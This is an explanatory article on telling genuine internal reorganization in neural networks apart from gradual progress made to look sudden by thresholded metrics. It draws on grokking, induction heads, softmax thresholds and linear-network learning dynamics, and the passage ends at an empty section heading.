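# Tests for whether a sudden change in training is an internal reorganization or gradual progress read through a threshold

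## Two explanations for a sudden improvement during training

A neural network learns through many small adjustments, and most measures of its performance improve gradually. On some tasks, though, performance stays near the level of guessing for a long time, then climbs to a high level in a much shorter stretch of training. Researchers explain this sudden improvement in two ways. Either the network's inner workings changed at that moment, or they had been improving gradually all along and the measurement made steady progress look like a jump. The performance curve can look the same in both cases.

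The difference matters for forecasting what a network will be able to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an ability can appear after a little more training, tests on an unfinished network offer limited assurance about the finished one. But if something inside the network was growing before the jump, a better measurement could have given warning.

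### Weights, checkpoints and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Each gradient step shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss on a batch of examples, and a training run takes thousands or millions of these steps. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run.

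Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer computes in layers, and the intermediate numbers it produces are its activations. Its attention heads move information between positions in the text. A mechanism is the set of parts that produce a given behaviour, together with the computation among them. Researchers call it a circuit when they have identified those parts. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, with components as nodes and flows of information as edges. Ablation means removing or neutralizing a component and measuring what the network can no longer do. Activation patching means replacing activations in one run of a network with those from another run to see what they cause.

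A transition is a short stretch of training in which some measured quantity changes much faster than it does before or after. Many papers call this a "phase transition" or "phase change", by analogy with melting ice. "Transition" alone is preferable because it implies nothing about the cause.

### Two transitions seen from outside

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. In their most dramatic run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table and was tested on the other half. Accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen half barely rose until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They called this late generalization grokking. The loss on the unseen half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and only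 then began to fall.

The climb looks sudden on a logarithmic axis of training steps, but it could take up as much as nine-tenths of the steps in the run. The long wait before the climb is at least as puzzling, because the network already fits its training examples and has little left to gain on them, yet it starts to generalize after a hundred times as many steps as it took to fit them.

The second example comes from language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) measured how much a model gains from having more preceding text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The gain was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under the natural logarithm) up to about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. A gain of 0.4 nats means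 that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early in it, as a geometric average. The overall training loss has a visible bump in the same window. Single-layer models show neither this bump nor the sudden increase in the gain.

After the transition, models predict repeated phrases better, but they do worse where a text departs from a phrase it used before. This is consistent with the appearance of induction heads in the same window. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Testing whether they cause the jump requires experiments on the network itself.

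### How a measurement can produce a jump

The argument that such jumps may come from the measurement developed in a related debate about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones lack it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered that many of the reported jumps came from how the models were scored. They compared finished models of different sizes rather than checkpoints of one model, but the same arithmetic applies if training steps replace size.

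Every number reported about a network comes from a readout, a function that turns the network's state into that number. A common readout is exact match, which scores an answer 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If an answer has 10 tokens and the network gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that the whole answer is right is p^10.

| Chance that a token is right (p) | Loss per token (−ln p) | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact match (p^10) |
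|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

If p rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.99, the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily too, but exact match barely changes over the first half of that range and then rises sharply. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.02 percentage points to exact match, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 adds 6.6 points, about 300 times as much, even though nothing special happens to the network at 0.95. Exact match is a thresholded metric, meaning that it stays nearly flat until an underlying quantity passes some level.

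A small test can also hide early progress. At p = 0.50 the true exact-match score is about one in a thousand, so the network will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. The plot then shows no ability, even though the network gets half of its tokens right.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked both effects on the arithmetic of the GPT-3 family. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the improvement looked much smoother, and when they generated more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at the emergent abilities that an earlier hand count had found on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. Perhaps most tellingly, they produced a jump deliberately. They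 took image-compressing networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, and got a sharp "emergent" ability to reconstruct images.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. If the ten tokens were always right or wrong together, exact match would equal p and the bend would vanish. Real answers lie somewhere between that case and full independence, so p^10 probably overstates the distortion in many tasks. They also say they do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They established that a jump in a thresholded metric is poor evidence for a jump in anything else, but this is not evidence that the network changed gradually.

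### The rival explanation

The other explanation is that the jump reflects an internal reorganization, which can take two forms. A new mechanism may take over the behaviour, as when a network that had memorized individual answers begins to compute them by a rule. Or a mechanism already in use may suddenly become stronger.

*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) treats emergence as the arrival of a new capability, which is a fact about the network and does not depend on any metric. On this view, some metrics will be sensitive to the new capability and others will not, so the only real way to find out whether it has emerged is to examine what changed in the network's learned representations.

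Both explanations can be true of the same jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a model that gradually learns several prerequisite features and then combines them into a new circuit, while the benchmark reports only a pass or a fail. The model does form a new mechanism, but the pass-or-fail scoring makes the change look more sudden than it is.

### Why a continuous metric does not decide the matter

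Anyone who reports a transition should first replace the thresholded metric with a continuous one, which changes in small steps when the network's outputs change in small steps. If the jump disappears, that suggests it was an artefact of the threshold, and if it survives, that suggests it was real, but neither result settles what happened inside the network.

A sudden jump in accuracy can also appear in continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports such a jump across the checkpoints of language models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Once the training loss had fallen below a certain level, both accuracy and the probability the model gave to the correct choice rose sharply. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors of the predicted probabilities and is better when lower, began to drop at the same point.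 All-or-nothing grading therefore cannot fully explain the jump, because the outputs themselves changed faster past that point.

A sharp bend in a continuous metric does not show that a mechanism changed abruptly. The function p^10 is continuous in p, yet it bends sharply enough to look like a jump even when p rises gradually. The horizontal axis also matters. A bend that is sharp when plotted against training loss can be gradual when plotted against training steps, because late in a run it may take many steps for the loss to fall slightly.

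The network may also contain thresholds of its own. For example, the softmax function, which turns a head's raw scores into attention weights, can convert a gradual change in those scores into an abrupt change in the head's output. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour and their contributions largely added up, yet the total effect was a sharp transition. Addition alone cannot produce this, because a sum of rising curves is never steeper, relative to its height, than the steepest curve in it. Some nonlinear step must follow the sum, either in the network or in the measurement.

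An apparent jump can also be due to chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares many training runs that differ only in their random seed, which fixes the initial weights and other random choices. On an addition task, the scores fell into separate clusters. They still did when the metric was the loss on the worst-predicted token of the answer, which is continuous, so thresholded scoring alone does not explain the clusters. But a plot with one run at each model size can show a jump just because one run landed in the lower cluster and the next in the upper, and the scores don't show how the networks in the two clusters differ internally.

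A smooth curve can hide sudden changes. The most common continuous metric is the average loss over a large body of text. Suppose a new mechanism suddenly cuts the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand. The average falls by only 0.002 nats, which is too little to notice on a plot of the whole run. If a network develops many such mechanisms at different times, the average loss can fall smoothly even though each one appears abruptly.

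A continuous metric can also improve smoothly because it measures the wrong thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) criticizes counting token edits in arithmetic for this reason. If a model answers 2724 when asked to add 4237 and 5487, it is off by 7000 from the correct answer, 9724, but the metric counts only one wrong token. This score may rise steadily while the model still cannot add.

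A model's mechanisms can also change without affecting its performance. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components that carry out an algorithm changed during training while the algorithm itself persisted. Similarly, Olsson and colleagues note that the constant gain of 0.4 nats after the induction-head transition does not show that the mechanisms behind it stayed the same, since the model's loss on the 50th token kept improving and a fixed gain over a better baseline is probably harder to achieve.

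So the shape of a performance curve, under any metric, is not enough to establish the cause of a sudden improvement. Berti and colleagues report that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, drawing on the study of complex systems, also concluded that neither an abrupt nor a smooth curve can show whether an ability is emergent without an identified internal mechanism.

Gradient steps move a model's weights, the weights determine its mechanisms, the mechanisms produce its outputs, and a readout turns the outputs into a reported score. Each gradient step changes the weights only slightly, yet in a sudden improvement the score jumps. Every test is meant to find where along this chain the gradual change became abrupt.

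## What would count as an internal reorganization

Researchers who say that a network reorganized during training may mean that something inside it changed quickly (rate), that a different mechanism took over the behaviour (kind), or that the network passed from one stable state to another, as water does when it freezes (phase). Many papers use the same words for all three, so readers can easily mistake evidence for one for evidence for another.

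### Rate, kind and phase

Judging how fast a network changed internally requires measuring something inside it, such as the share of attention one head gives to the previous token. The change is abrupt if this quantity goes from 10% to 90% of its total change within a small fraction of the training run. Another quantity in the same network may change slowly over the same steps, so anyone who calls the change abrupt has to say which quantity they measured.

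Claims about the rate of change often use the term "phase transition." For example, *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts "phase transitions" in image classifiers. It detects them by tracking how well the network's internals separate the classes and looking for changes from one pass over the training data to the next. This count measures how often the internals changed quickly, but it doesn't identify a mechanism or a stable state.

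In an internal reorganization, different parts of the model produce the behaviour before and after the change, or the same parts carry out a different computation. For example, if removing part A ruins the behaviour at step 1,000 but has no effect at step 20,000, and the reverse is true of part B, then the mechanism has changed, however long the change took.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives the stricter definition used in physics, where a phase is a large-scale regime whose behaviour stays qualitatively the same under small changes. Changing a control parameter, such as temperature, can move a system from one phase to another. An order parameter is a simple quantity whose value differs between phases. It jumps in a first-order transition. In a second-order transition, it grows continuously from zero, but its curve has a kink or an infinite slope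 at the critical point.

Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system has a phase transition, because the curves of finite systems are smooth. Evidence for a transition therefore has to come from comparing systems of increasing size and showing that their curves get steeper. Lavie and colleagues explain the steepening by considering two competing states. The odds in favour of the better state are about exp(ΛΔ), where Λ grows with the size of the system and Δ is the advantage per unit of size. With Δ = 0.01, the odds are 1.1 to 1 at Λ = 10 and about 22,000 to 1 at Λ = 1,000. A tiny change in the control parameter that reverses the sign of Δ therefore switches a large system almost completely from one state to the other. Physicists call a change a crossover if it stays smooth however large the system gets.

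Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to meet this standard in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained transformers of one design to add modulo a prime p, treated p as the size of the system, and varied the fraction of the addition table used for training. For their order parameter, they compared the variance of the hidden representations along the five strongest directions with the variance along all the others. They rejected test accuracy because it does not probe the network's internal geometry.

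As p grew, the rise in this quantity became steeper and settled near a training fraction of 0.4. The peak in its variance across random seeds also kept growing with p, whereas in a smooth crossover it should level off. This is decent evidence for a phase transition, though Bi and colleagues tested the peak's growth against only one simple levelling-off curve and could not determine whether the transition was first-order or second-order.

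### Why none of the three implies the others

A mechanism can change without a phase transition. Lavie and colleagues trained a single attention layer to output, at each position, the token one position earlier. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, a layer trained on 100 sequences spread its attention evenly over the text. The correct pattern, attention to the previous token, began to appear at 300 sequences and was sharp by 800, a smooth crossover from pooling to copying. With softmax attention, the same task produced a first-order jump near 300 sequences.

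A change can be fast without involving a new mechanism or a new phase. For example, if a researcher raises the learning rate, an attention head that already performs a task may double its output within a hundred steps. The head still performs the same task, and there is no reason to expect the change to become more abrupt in larger networks.

A phase transition can be slow. Melting is a first-order transition, but a block of ice can take hours to melt. The experiments of Bi and colleagues and of Lavie and colleagues compare separately trained networks, so they show how the end state depends on the amount of data, but not how quickly any one network reached it.

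A phase transition does not require a new mechanism. Liquid water and steam are both disordered arrangements of the same molecules and differ mainly in density. An attention head could likewise have two stable strengths, one weak and one strong. Lavie and colleagues describe their softmax jump both as a move from pooling to copying and as a move from weak to strong copying.

### Four invented networks

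A change's speed and its kind can combine in four ways. Suppose a network adds long numbers and is tested on ten-digit sums that were not in its training data. It can use a lookup part, which stores digit patterns from training and gets half the digits right by matching similar patterns, or a rule part, which adds column by column. In all four cases below, the chance of getting a digit right rises from 0.50 to 0.99, either within 50 training steps or steadily over 10,000.

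| | Abrupt internal change (50 steps) | Gradual internal change (10,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| **New mechanism** | The rule part replaces the lookup part. An observer sees exact match and loss per digit both jump. An experimenter who removes parts finds that the network needs the lookup part before the jump and the rule part after it. | The rule part slowly replaces the lookup part. An observer sees the loss fall slowly and exact match rise late and steeply. An experimenter finds that the network needs both parts midway. |
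| **Same mechanism** | The network uses the rule part throughout, but noise drowns out much of its output until its strength jumps. An observer sees exact match and loss both jump. An experimenter finds that the network always needs the rule part, and that amplifying this part before the jump gives the later performance early. | The rule part slowly gets stronger. An observer sees the loss fall slowly and exact match rise late and steeply. An experimenter finds that the network always needs the rule part, and that the damage from removing it grows steadily. |

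The loss shows whether the change was fast, but an observer can't determine from any score whether the mechanism was new. Exact match isn't a reliable measure even of speed, because it also rises steeply when progress is gradual.

Three of the four networks reorganized in some sense. Only the network whose existing mechanism slowly strengthened fits the view that the jump came entirely from the measurement. In the network where a new mechanism slowly took over, both explanations hold, because the network reorganized and the measurement made that gradual change look sudden.

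### The argument from a surviving jump

People often infer a reorganization from a jump that survives in a continuous metric. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Exact-match accuracy jumped at a certain point in training.
2. A thresholded metric can turn gradual progress into a jump, but a continuous metric cannot.
3. A continuous metric, such as loss per token, jumped at the same point.
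4. So the network's outputs changed abruptly.
5. Outputs change abruptly only if the whole mechanism behind them does.
6. A mechanism that changes abruptly is a new mechanism.
7. So a new mechanism took over.

A metric can rise sharply even when the model improves gradually. For example, if p is the probability of the correct token, a score of p^10 bends sharply upward as p rises steadily. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at the output probabilities directly. If p itself rises from 0.1 to 0.9 within 50 steps, the model's outputs have changed suddenly, regardless of the metric.

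Line 5 fails because the network may itself contain a threshold, such as the softmax. Line 6 fails because the speed of a change doesn't determine what kind of change it is. The invented network whose rule part suddenly got stronger is a counterexample.

### Emergence as a better description

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes reserving the word "emergence" for cases where researchers have identified coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour. No performance curve can meet this standard. The coarse-grained variables must screen off the details, meaning that once they are known, the weights and activations add nothing to the prediction. In symbols, P(B | H, W) = P(B | H), where H is the coarse-grained variables, W is the weights and activations, and B is the behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts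 the flow of water from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure without tracking molecules.

Emergence in this sense can be gradual, and a jump in performance is not enough to establish it. Krakauer and colleagues mention a program that works only once its final control loop is in place. Adding the loop makes performance jump, but they do not call the improvement emergent. They also argue that a trained network's behaviour alone cannot show that it has entered a new phase, because training adjusts every component and may simply have programmed the ability in.

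Few cases so far qualify as internal reorganizations. Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. They see only weak evidence that this representation causes the correct predictions, and cite another study that described it as a "bag of heuristics". They consider syntax acquisition, as reported in one study, a candidate because the loss fell as a new syntactic structure appeared inside the model.

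The criterion is whether a good high-level description of the network exists, which is not quite the same as whether the network changed. To show a change of kind, a researcher needs one such description of the network before the transition and a different one after it.

The criterion may also be too strict. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that abilities arise from the cooperation of many simple nonlinear units, and that nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole analytically from the units. If so, a network could acquire a new way of doing a task that has no compact description, and the criterion would miss it. But Havlík's account provides no way to distinguish such a network from one that improved gradually. Finding a description that meets the criterion is therefore strong evidence of a reorganization, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that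 no such description exists. Researchers may also have looked for the wrong type of description. Barez and colleagues point out that work in the 1990s described recurrent networks as finite-state automata, which move between a limited number of states, rather than as circuits.

### How the answer depends on the description

A more serious problem is that two researchers can describe the same network differently. Many networks that learn addition modulo n place the numbers around a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) distinguishes two algorithms for then computing the sum. The "clock" adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplication, while the "pizza" averages their points on the circle and needs only absolute values.

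In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the pizza and clock algorithms are both versions of one abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. A network that moved from the pizza to the clock would have changed its mechanism under a finer description that distinguishes the two, but not under the coarser, abstract one.

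Even at a single moment, a network may not have a unique description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an exhaustive search through candidate explanations of very small networks that had learned Boolean functions. Several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, and several algorithms causally matched its internals.

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers map its activations to the algorithm's variables, swap in values from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In the paper's experiments, even language models with random weights scored 100% on a task that involves identifying the indirect object of a sentence.

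They also found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. The apparent date of a transition therefore depends on how restricted the map is. A researcher using a very flexible map could find the algorithm at every checkpoint, including the untrained one, while a researcher using a more restricted map would first find it later in training.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial result. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can have clearly non-linear representations, but nobody has yet found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models. It also helps to choose the level of description and the type of map before looking at the checkpoints, and to keep both the same throughout.

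### Mechanistic emergence and order parameters

Zhao's definition of mechanistic emergence requires a change in the mechanism. Let s be the quantity that grows, such as model size or training time, H_s the mechanism, and A_s the measured ability. The ability is mechanistically emergent if H_s approaches a limit that differs qualitatively from the earlier mechanism, and A_s equals Φ(H_s) plus an error that vanishes as s grows. The function Φ maps the state of the mechanism to the measured ability.

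Zhao and Krakauer et al. both require an internal variable that accounts for the behaviour, but neither requires it to change abruptly. Krakauer et al. emphasize compression more, while Zhao requires a new mechanism and asks for interventions. The evidence should include a feature or circuit that predicts the ability, an ablation that removes it, a patch that restores it, and a simple mathematical model that predicts the threshold.

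Zhao does not say exactly what "qualitatively different" means, so the clock and the pizza remain a hard case.

Zhao also advises that an order parameter should be near 0 while the network memorizes and near 1 once it follows the rule. It should track the mechanism and be distinct from the metric it is meant to explain. The transition should also become sharper or more stable under controlled changes in width, data or compute. The order parameter of Bi and colleagues is independent of accuracy and sharpens with p. However, it measures only how concentrated the representations are, so it cannot identify the network's algorithm.

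### What each explanation predicts

The table below lists what we would expect to see at the moment of the jump under each explanation. If a new mechanism takes over gradually, the ablation result in the last column still holds, but the switch is slow. The table has no column for phase transitions because a single training run cannot establish one. The last three rows are rougher because they concern the loss around or between sets of weights, which is only loosely connected to mechanisms. The local learning coefficient in the final row measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss falls.

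| Test | Same mechanism grows gradually; the readout has a threshold | One part grows gradually; the network has an internal threshold | Same mechanism strengthens abruptly | New mechanism takes over abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several continuous measurements | Most change steadily | Those before the threshold change steadily; those after it jump | Those that depend on the mechanism jump | Those of the new mechanism rise as those of the old one fall |
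| Ablation at each checkpoint | The same parts matter; the damage grows steadily | Removing the gradual part does little damage before the jump and much more after it | The same parts matter; the damage jumps | Different parts matter before and after |
| Patching later activations into an earlier checkpoint | Later donors help slightly more each time | A slightly later version of the gradual part can trigger the jump | The stronger activations help at once | The new activations help only if the earlier network can use them |
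| Interventions on timing | A new cutoff moves the jump without retraining | A small push to the gradual part can move the jump a long way | Boosting the mechanism brings the jump forward | Blocking the new mechanism delays or prevents the jump |
| Weight movement | No burst | A burst only if the threshold lies in the training dynamics | Probably a burst in the mechanism's own weights | Probably a burst in the weights of the new parts |
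| Curvature of the loss | No change tied to the jump | Possibly a change near the threshold | Possibly a brief change | Possibly a lasting change |
| Loss barrier between the weights before and after | None | Probably none | Probably none | Possible |
| Local learning coefficient | No step | No firm prediction | Probably little change | Probably a step to a new level |

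## Thresholds inside the network

If the threshold is inside the network, the jump usually still appears under a continuous metric, because the outputs change quickly even though the component that drives them grows steadily.

### Softmax attention

The softmax turns an attention head's raw scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the head looks at 100 tokens and the score of the right one exceeds all the others by the same margin d. The right token then gets a weight of

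e^d / (e^d + 99) = 1 / (1 + 99e^(−d)).

| Margin d | Weight on the right token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.97 |

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, arrive at the same formula for a small transformer that sees 100 labelled items and must give the label of one of them. Here, d is how strongly the head matches identical items.

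On its own, this threshold is rather soft. The margin d must rise by 4.4 to take the weight from 10% to 90%, however many tokens there are. Adding tokens only moves the midpoint, from 4.6 for 100 tokens to 9.2 for 10,000. If d rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 10,000 training steps, the weight takes 4,400 steps to make that climb, which few people would call sudden.

The transition is sharper when one attention head depends on another. If the margin in a later head is ten times the weight that an earlier head puts on its correct token, the later head's weight climbs from 10% to 90% in 1,900 steps instead of 4,400. Induction heads depend on a chain like this, because the later head can find its match only if an earlier head has recorded which token precedes each token.

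In the simplest case, a continuous metric can undo the softmax. If a single head copies the token it attends to directly to the output, the probability of the right token roughly equals the attention weight. The loss is then 4.6, 2.7, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.03 for the five margins in the table. It falls fairly steadily at first because the logarithm in the loss cancels the exponential in the softmax. With two stacked heads, the two no longer cancel, and the loss falls by 0.6 over the first two units of the earlier head's margin and by 2.6 over the next two.

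The softmax also slows learning. A small increase in the margin d raises the attention weight w by w(1 − w) per unit, which is about 0.01 when attention is spread evenly over 100 tokens and 0.25 when w is one half. The training signal that would raise the margin is multiplied by this factor, so a head learns slowly where to attend while its attention is spread over many tokens.

Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, found a similar effect in networks trained on images of two digits and two garments. The network had to classify one garment if the digits matched and the other if they did not, and it was trained only on the final answer. The networks first learned to classify one of the two garments at random, stayed at roughly 50% accuracy, and then suddenly improved to about 90%. The loss dropped suddenly at the same time. During the plateau, the gradients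 on the weights that set the attention scores were three to ten times smaller than those on the weights that determine what an attention head passes on.

When Hoffmann and colleagues rescaled the scores to exaggerate small differences, the jump came at epoch 28 on average instead of 207 (an epoch is one pass over the training data). All ten runs made the jump, up from seven, and final accuracy was about the same. This is good evidence that the softmax caused the delay on this task. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) also reports hidden progress in attention before the loss drops.

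### Weights that multiply

A network can jump even if it contains no softmax or any other nonlinear function. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), the smallest case comes down to two weights, a and b, applied one after the other, so that the network multiplies its input by ab. Training should bring ab to a target s, and the loss is (s − ab)²/2. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

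a′ = b(s − ab) and b′ = a(s − ab).

Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight. Both therefore change slowly while they are close to zero, and each speeds up the other as it grows.

Now write u for the product ab. The product rule gives u′ = a′b + ab′ = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the weights start equal they stay equal, so a² and b² are both u, and

u′ = 2u(s − u).

To solve this, look at ln(u/(s − u)). Its rate of change is u′/u + u′/(s − u) = 2(s − u) + 2u = 2s, which is constant. So this logarithm rises along a straight line, and solving for u gives the logistic curve

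u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u(0) − 1)e^(−2st)).

With s = 1 and u(0) = 0.000001, the numbers are as follows.

| Time t | u | Loss | ln u | ln(u/(1 − u)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.5000 | −13.8 | −13.8 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.4999 | −9.8 | −9.8 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.497 | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.370 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.005 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.000002 | −0.002 | 6.2 |

u reaches half its final value at about t = 6.9, and its rise from 10% to 90% of that value takes about 2.2 units of time. By t = 4, the loss has fallen by less than 1%, but u has grown about 3,000-fold, with ln u rising by 2 per unit of time from the start.

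A network with a single weight b has no plateau, because b changes at a rate of s − b, which is largest at the start. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) show in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that linear networks with one and two layers can compute the same functions, but only the two-layer ones learn along an S-shaped curve when they start from small weights. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but not the rise, so the rise takes up a smaller share of training. With u(0) at one in a trillion, the halfway point moves to 13.8 and the rise still takes 2.2.

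The S-shape also depends on how the starting weights split the product. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) derives a solution that is S-shaped when the two layers start out balanced and becomes a plain exponential approach in another limit. Suppose a starts at 2 and b at 0.0000005 in the two-weight network. The product is still one in a million, so the network's initial output is the same as before. But a² + b² starts at about 4 instead of two in a million, so u passes 90% of its target before t = 0.6. Two networks can therefore have identical outputs at the start and end of training even though only one plateaus in between.

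More factors make the jump sharper. An attention head's output depends on four weight matrices (query, key, value and output), which can be crudely modeled as a product of four equal weights. The same derivation then gives u′ = 4u^1.5(s − u). If every weight starts at 0.1 and s = 1, the four-weight product gets halfway at about t = 50, compared with 2.3 for a product of two, but its rise from 10% to 90% takes only about 1.8. S-shaped curves should appear whenever good performance needs several components at once, because each component gets a useful training signal only to the extent that the others already work.

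In larger linear networks, the correlations between inputs and outputs break down into separate patterns, called modes, each with its own strength s. Saxe and colleagues show that under suitable starting conditions each mode follows its own logistic curve, like the two-weight curve, and stronger modes are learned first. With u(0) at one in a million, a mode of strength 1 gets halfway at t = 6.9, one of strength 0.5 at 13.1 and one of strength 0.25 at 24.9. A network learning the properties of canaries, salmon, oaks and roses separates animals from plants first and birds from fish later, in distinct steps. If there are hundreds of modes with similar strengths, the steps overlap and the total loss looks smooth.

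Simulations of linear networks with small random weights came close to these curves. One network with a nonlinear hidden layer did too, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this match probably depends on the task. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) reports a similar pattern in transformers, where the difference between the current and starting weights gradually gains independent directions during training.

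### Two mechanisms competing for one output

The next word after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are". Suppose a language model has one mechanism that matches the verb to the nearest noun and favours "is", and another that matches it to the subject and favours "are". Over 10,000 training steps, the nearest-noun mechanism's score for "is" falls steadily from 20 to 0, and the subject mechanism's score for "are" rises steadily from 0 to 20.

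The model's preferred word switches in a single step, at step 5,000. The probability of "are" changes less abruptly, taking about 1,100 steps to go from 10% to 90%. The loss falls steadily from 20 to nearly zero over the first half of training and then stays there. The usual advice to use a continuous metric works here, revealing the gradual progress, because the competition takes place in the last stage before the output.

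The competition can also happen in an earlier layer. There, the same two scores, changing at the same steady pace, feed the softmax of an attention head, whose weights determine which noun a later layer uses to choose the verb. If that later layer favours "are" by 20 when all the attention is on "keys", favours "is" by 20 when it is all on "cabinet", and varies linearly in between, the loss is still above 19 at step 4,000 but falls to 0.7 by step 5,000. So whether the loss shows a jump depends on where in the network the two mechanisms compete.

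Mechanisms can also compete for the training signal. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, one part of the network memorizes the labels of items and another, the attention head, looks them up in the context. The network adds the two parts' scores, but each part still hinders the other's learning because gradient descent updates both in proportion to the remaining error, which shrinks as either part improves.

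Their equations combine the softmax, the multiplying weights and the competition. Let d be the matching strength, v the strength with which the head passes on the label it finds, and c the average remaining error. Near the start,

d′ = (c/100)·v·e^d and v′ = (c/100)·(e^d − kv),

where k is a number between 0 and 1. The factor of 1/100 comes from the softmax over 100 items, v and e^d multiply, and c shrinks as the memorizing part improves. If memorization never gets anywhere, c stays near 1/2. Starting from zero and leaving out the braking term kv, the equations then give a wait of about 250 units of time. Halfway through, d is only 0.23, and after 90% of the wait it is about 1.4, which puts less than 4% of the attention on the right item. Nearly all of the visible change falls in the last tenth.

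If memorization finishes first, the lookup mechanism never forms. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks that differed only in their random seed, with close to the critical number of items to memorize, about 10,000. Most networks either learned to look up labels fairly early or never did. The theory also predicted that this critical number grows with the length of the context to the power 1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. This close match strongly supports a race between memorization and lookup, at least in this one-layer network. Explanations of grokking also involve a similar competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits.

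*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports both abrupt and gradual changes in the same architecture. Two-layer transformers learned to predict sequences in which each state depends only on the one before, according to one of a fixed set of random transition rules. When the training data contained many rules, a network first counted how often each state occurred, then abruptly formed an induction head, which tracks which state follows which. When there were few rules, the network memorized them and gradually shifted from recognizing a rule by how often each state occurred to recognizing it by pairs of states.

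The induction head took the same time to appear regardless of the number of rules, as long as there were enough for it to appear at all. This is expected if the two mechanisms are in a race and only memorization gets slower with more rules. For intermediate numbers of rules, the network first used the induction head and later gradually shifted to memorizing. All of these networks use softmax attention, so softmax alone is not enough to make a transition abrupt.

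### Does the two-weight network reorganize?

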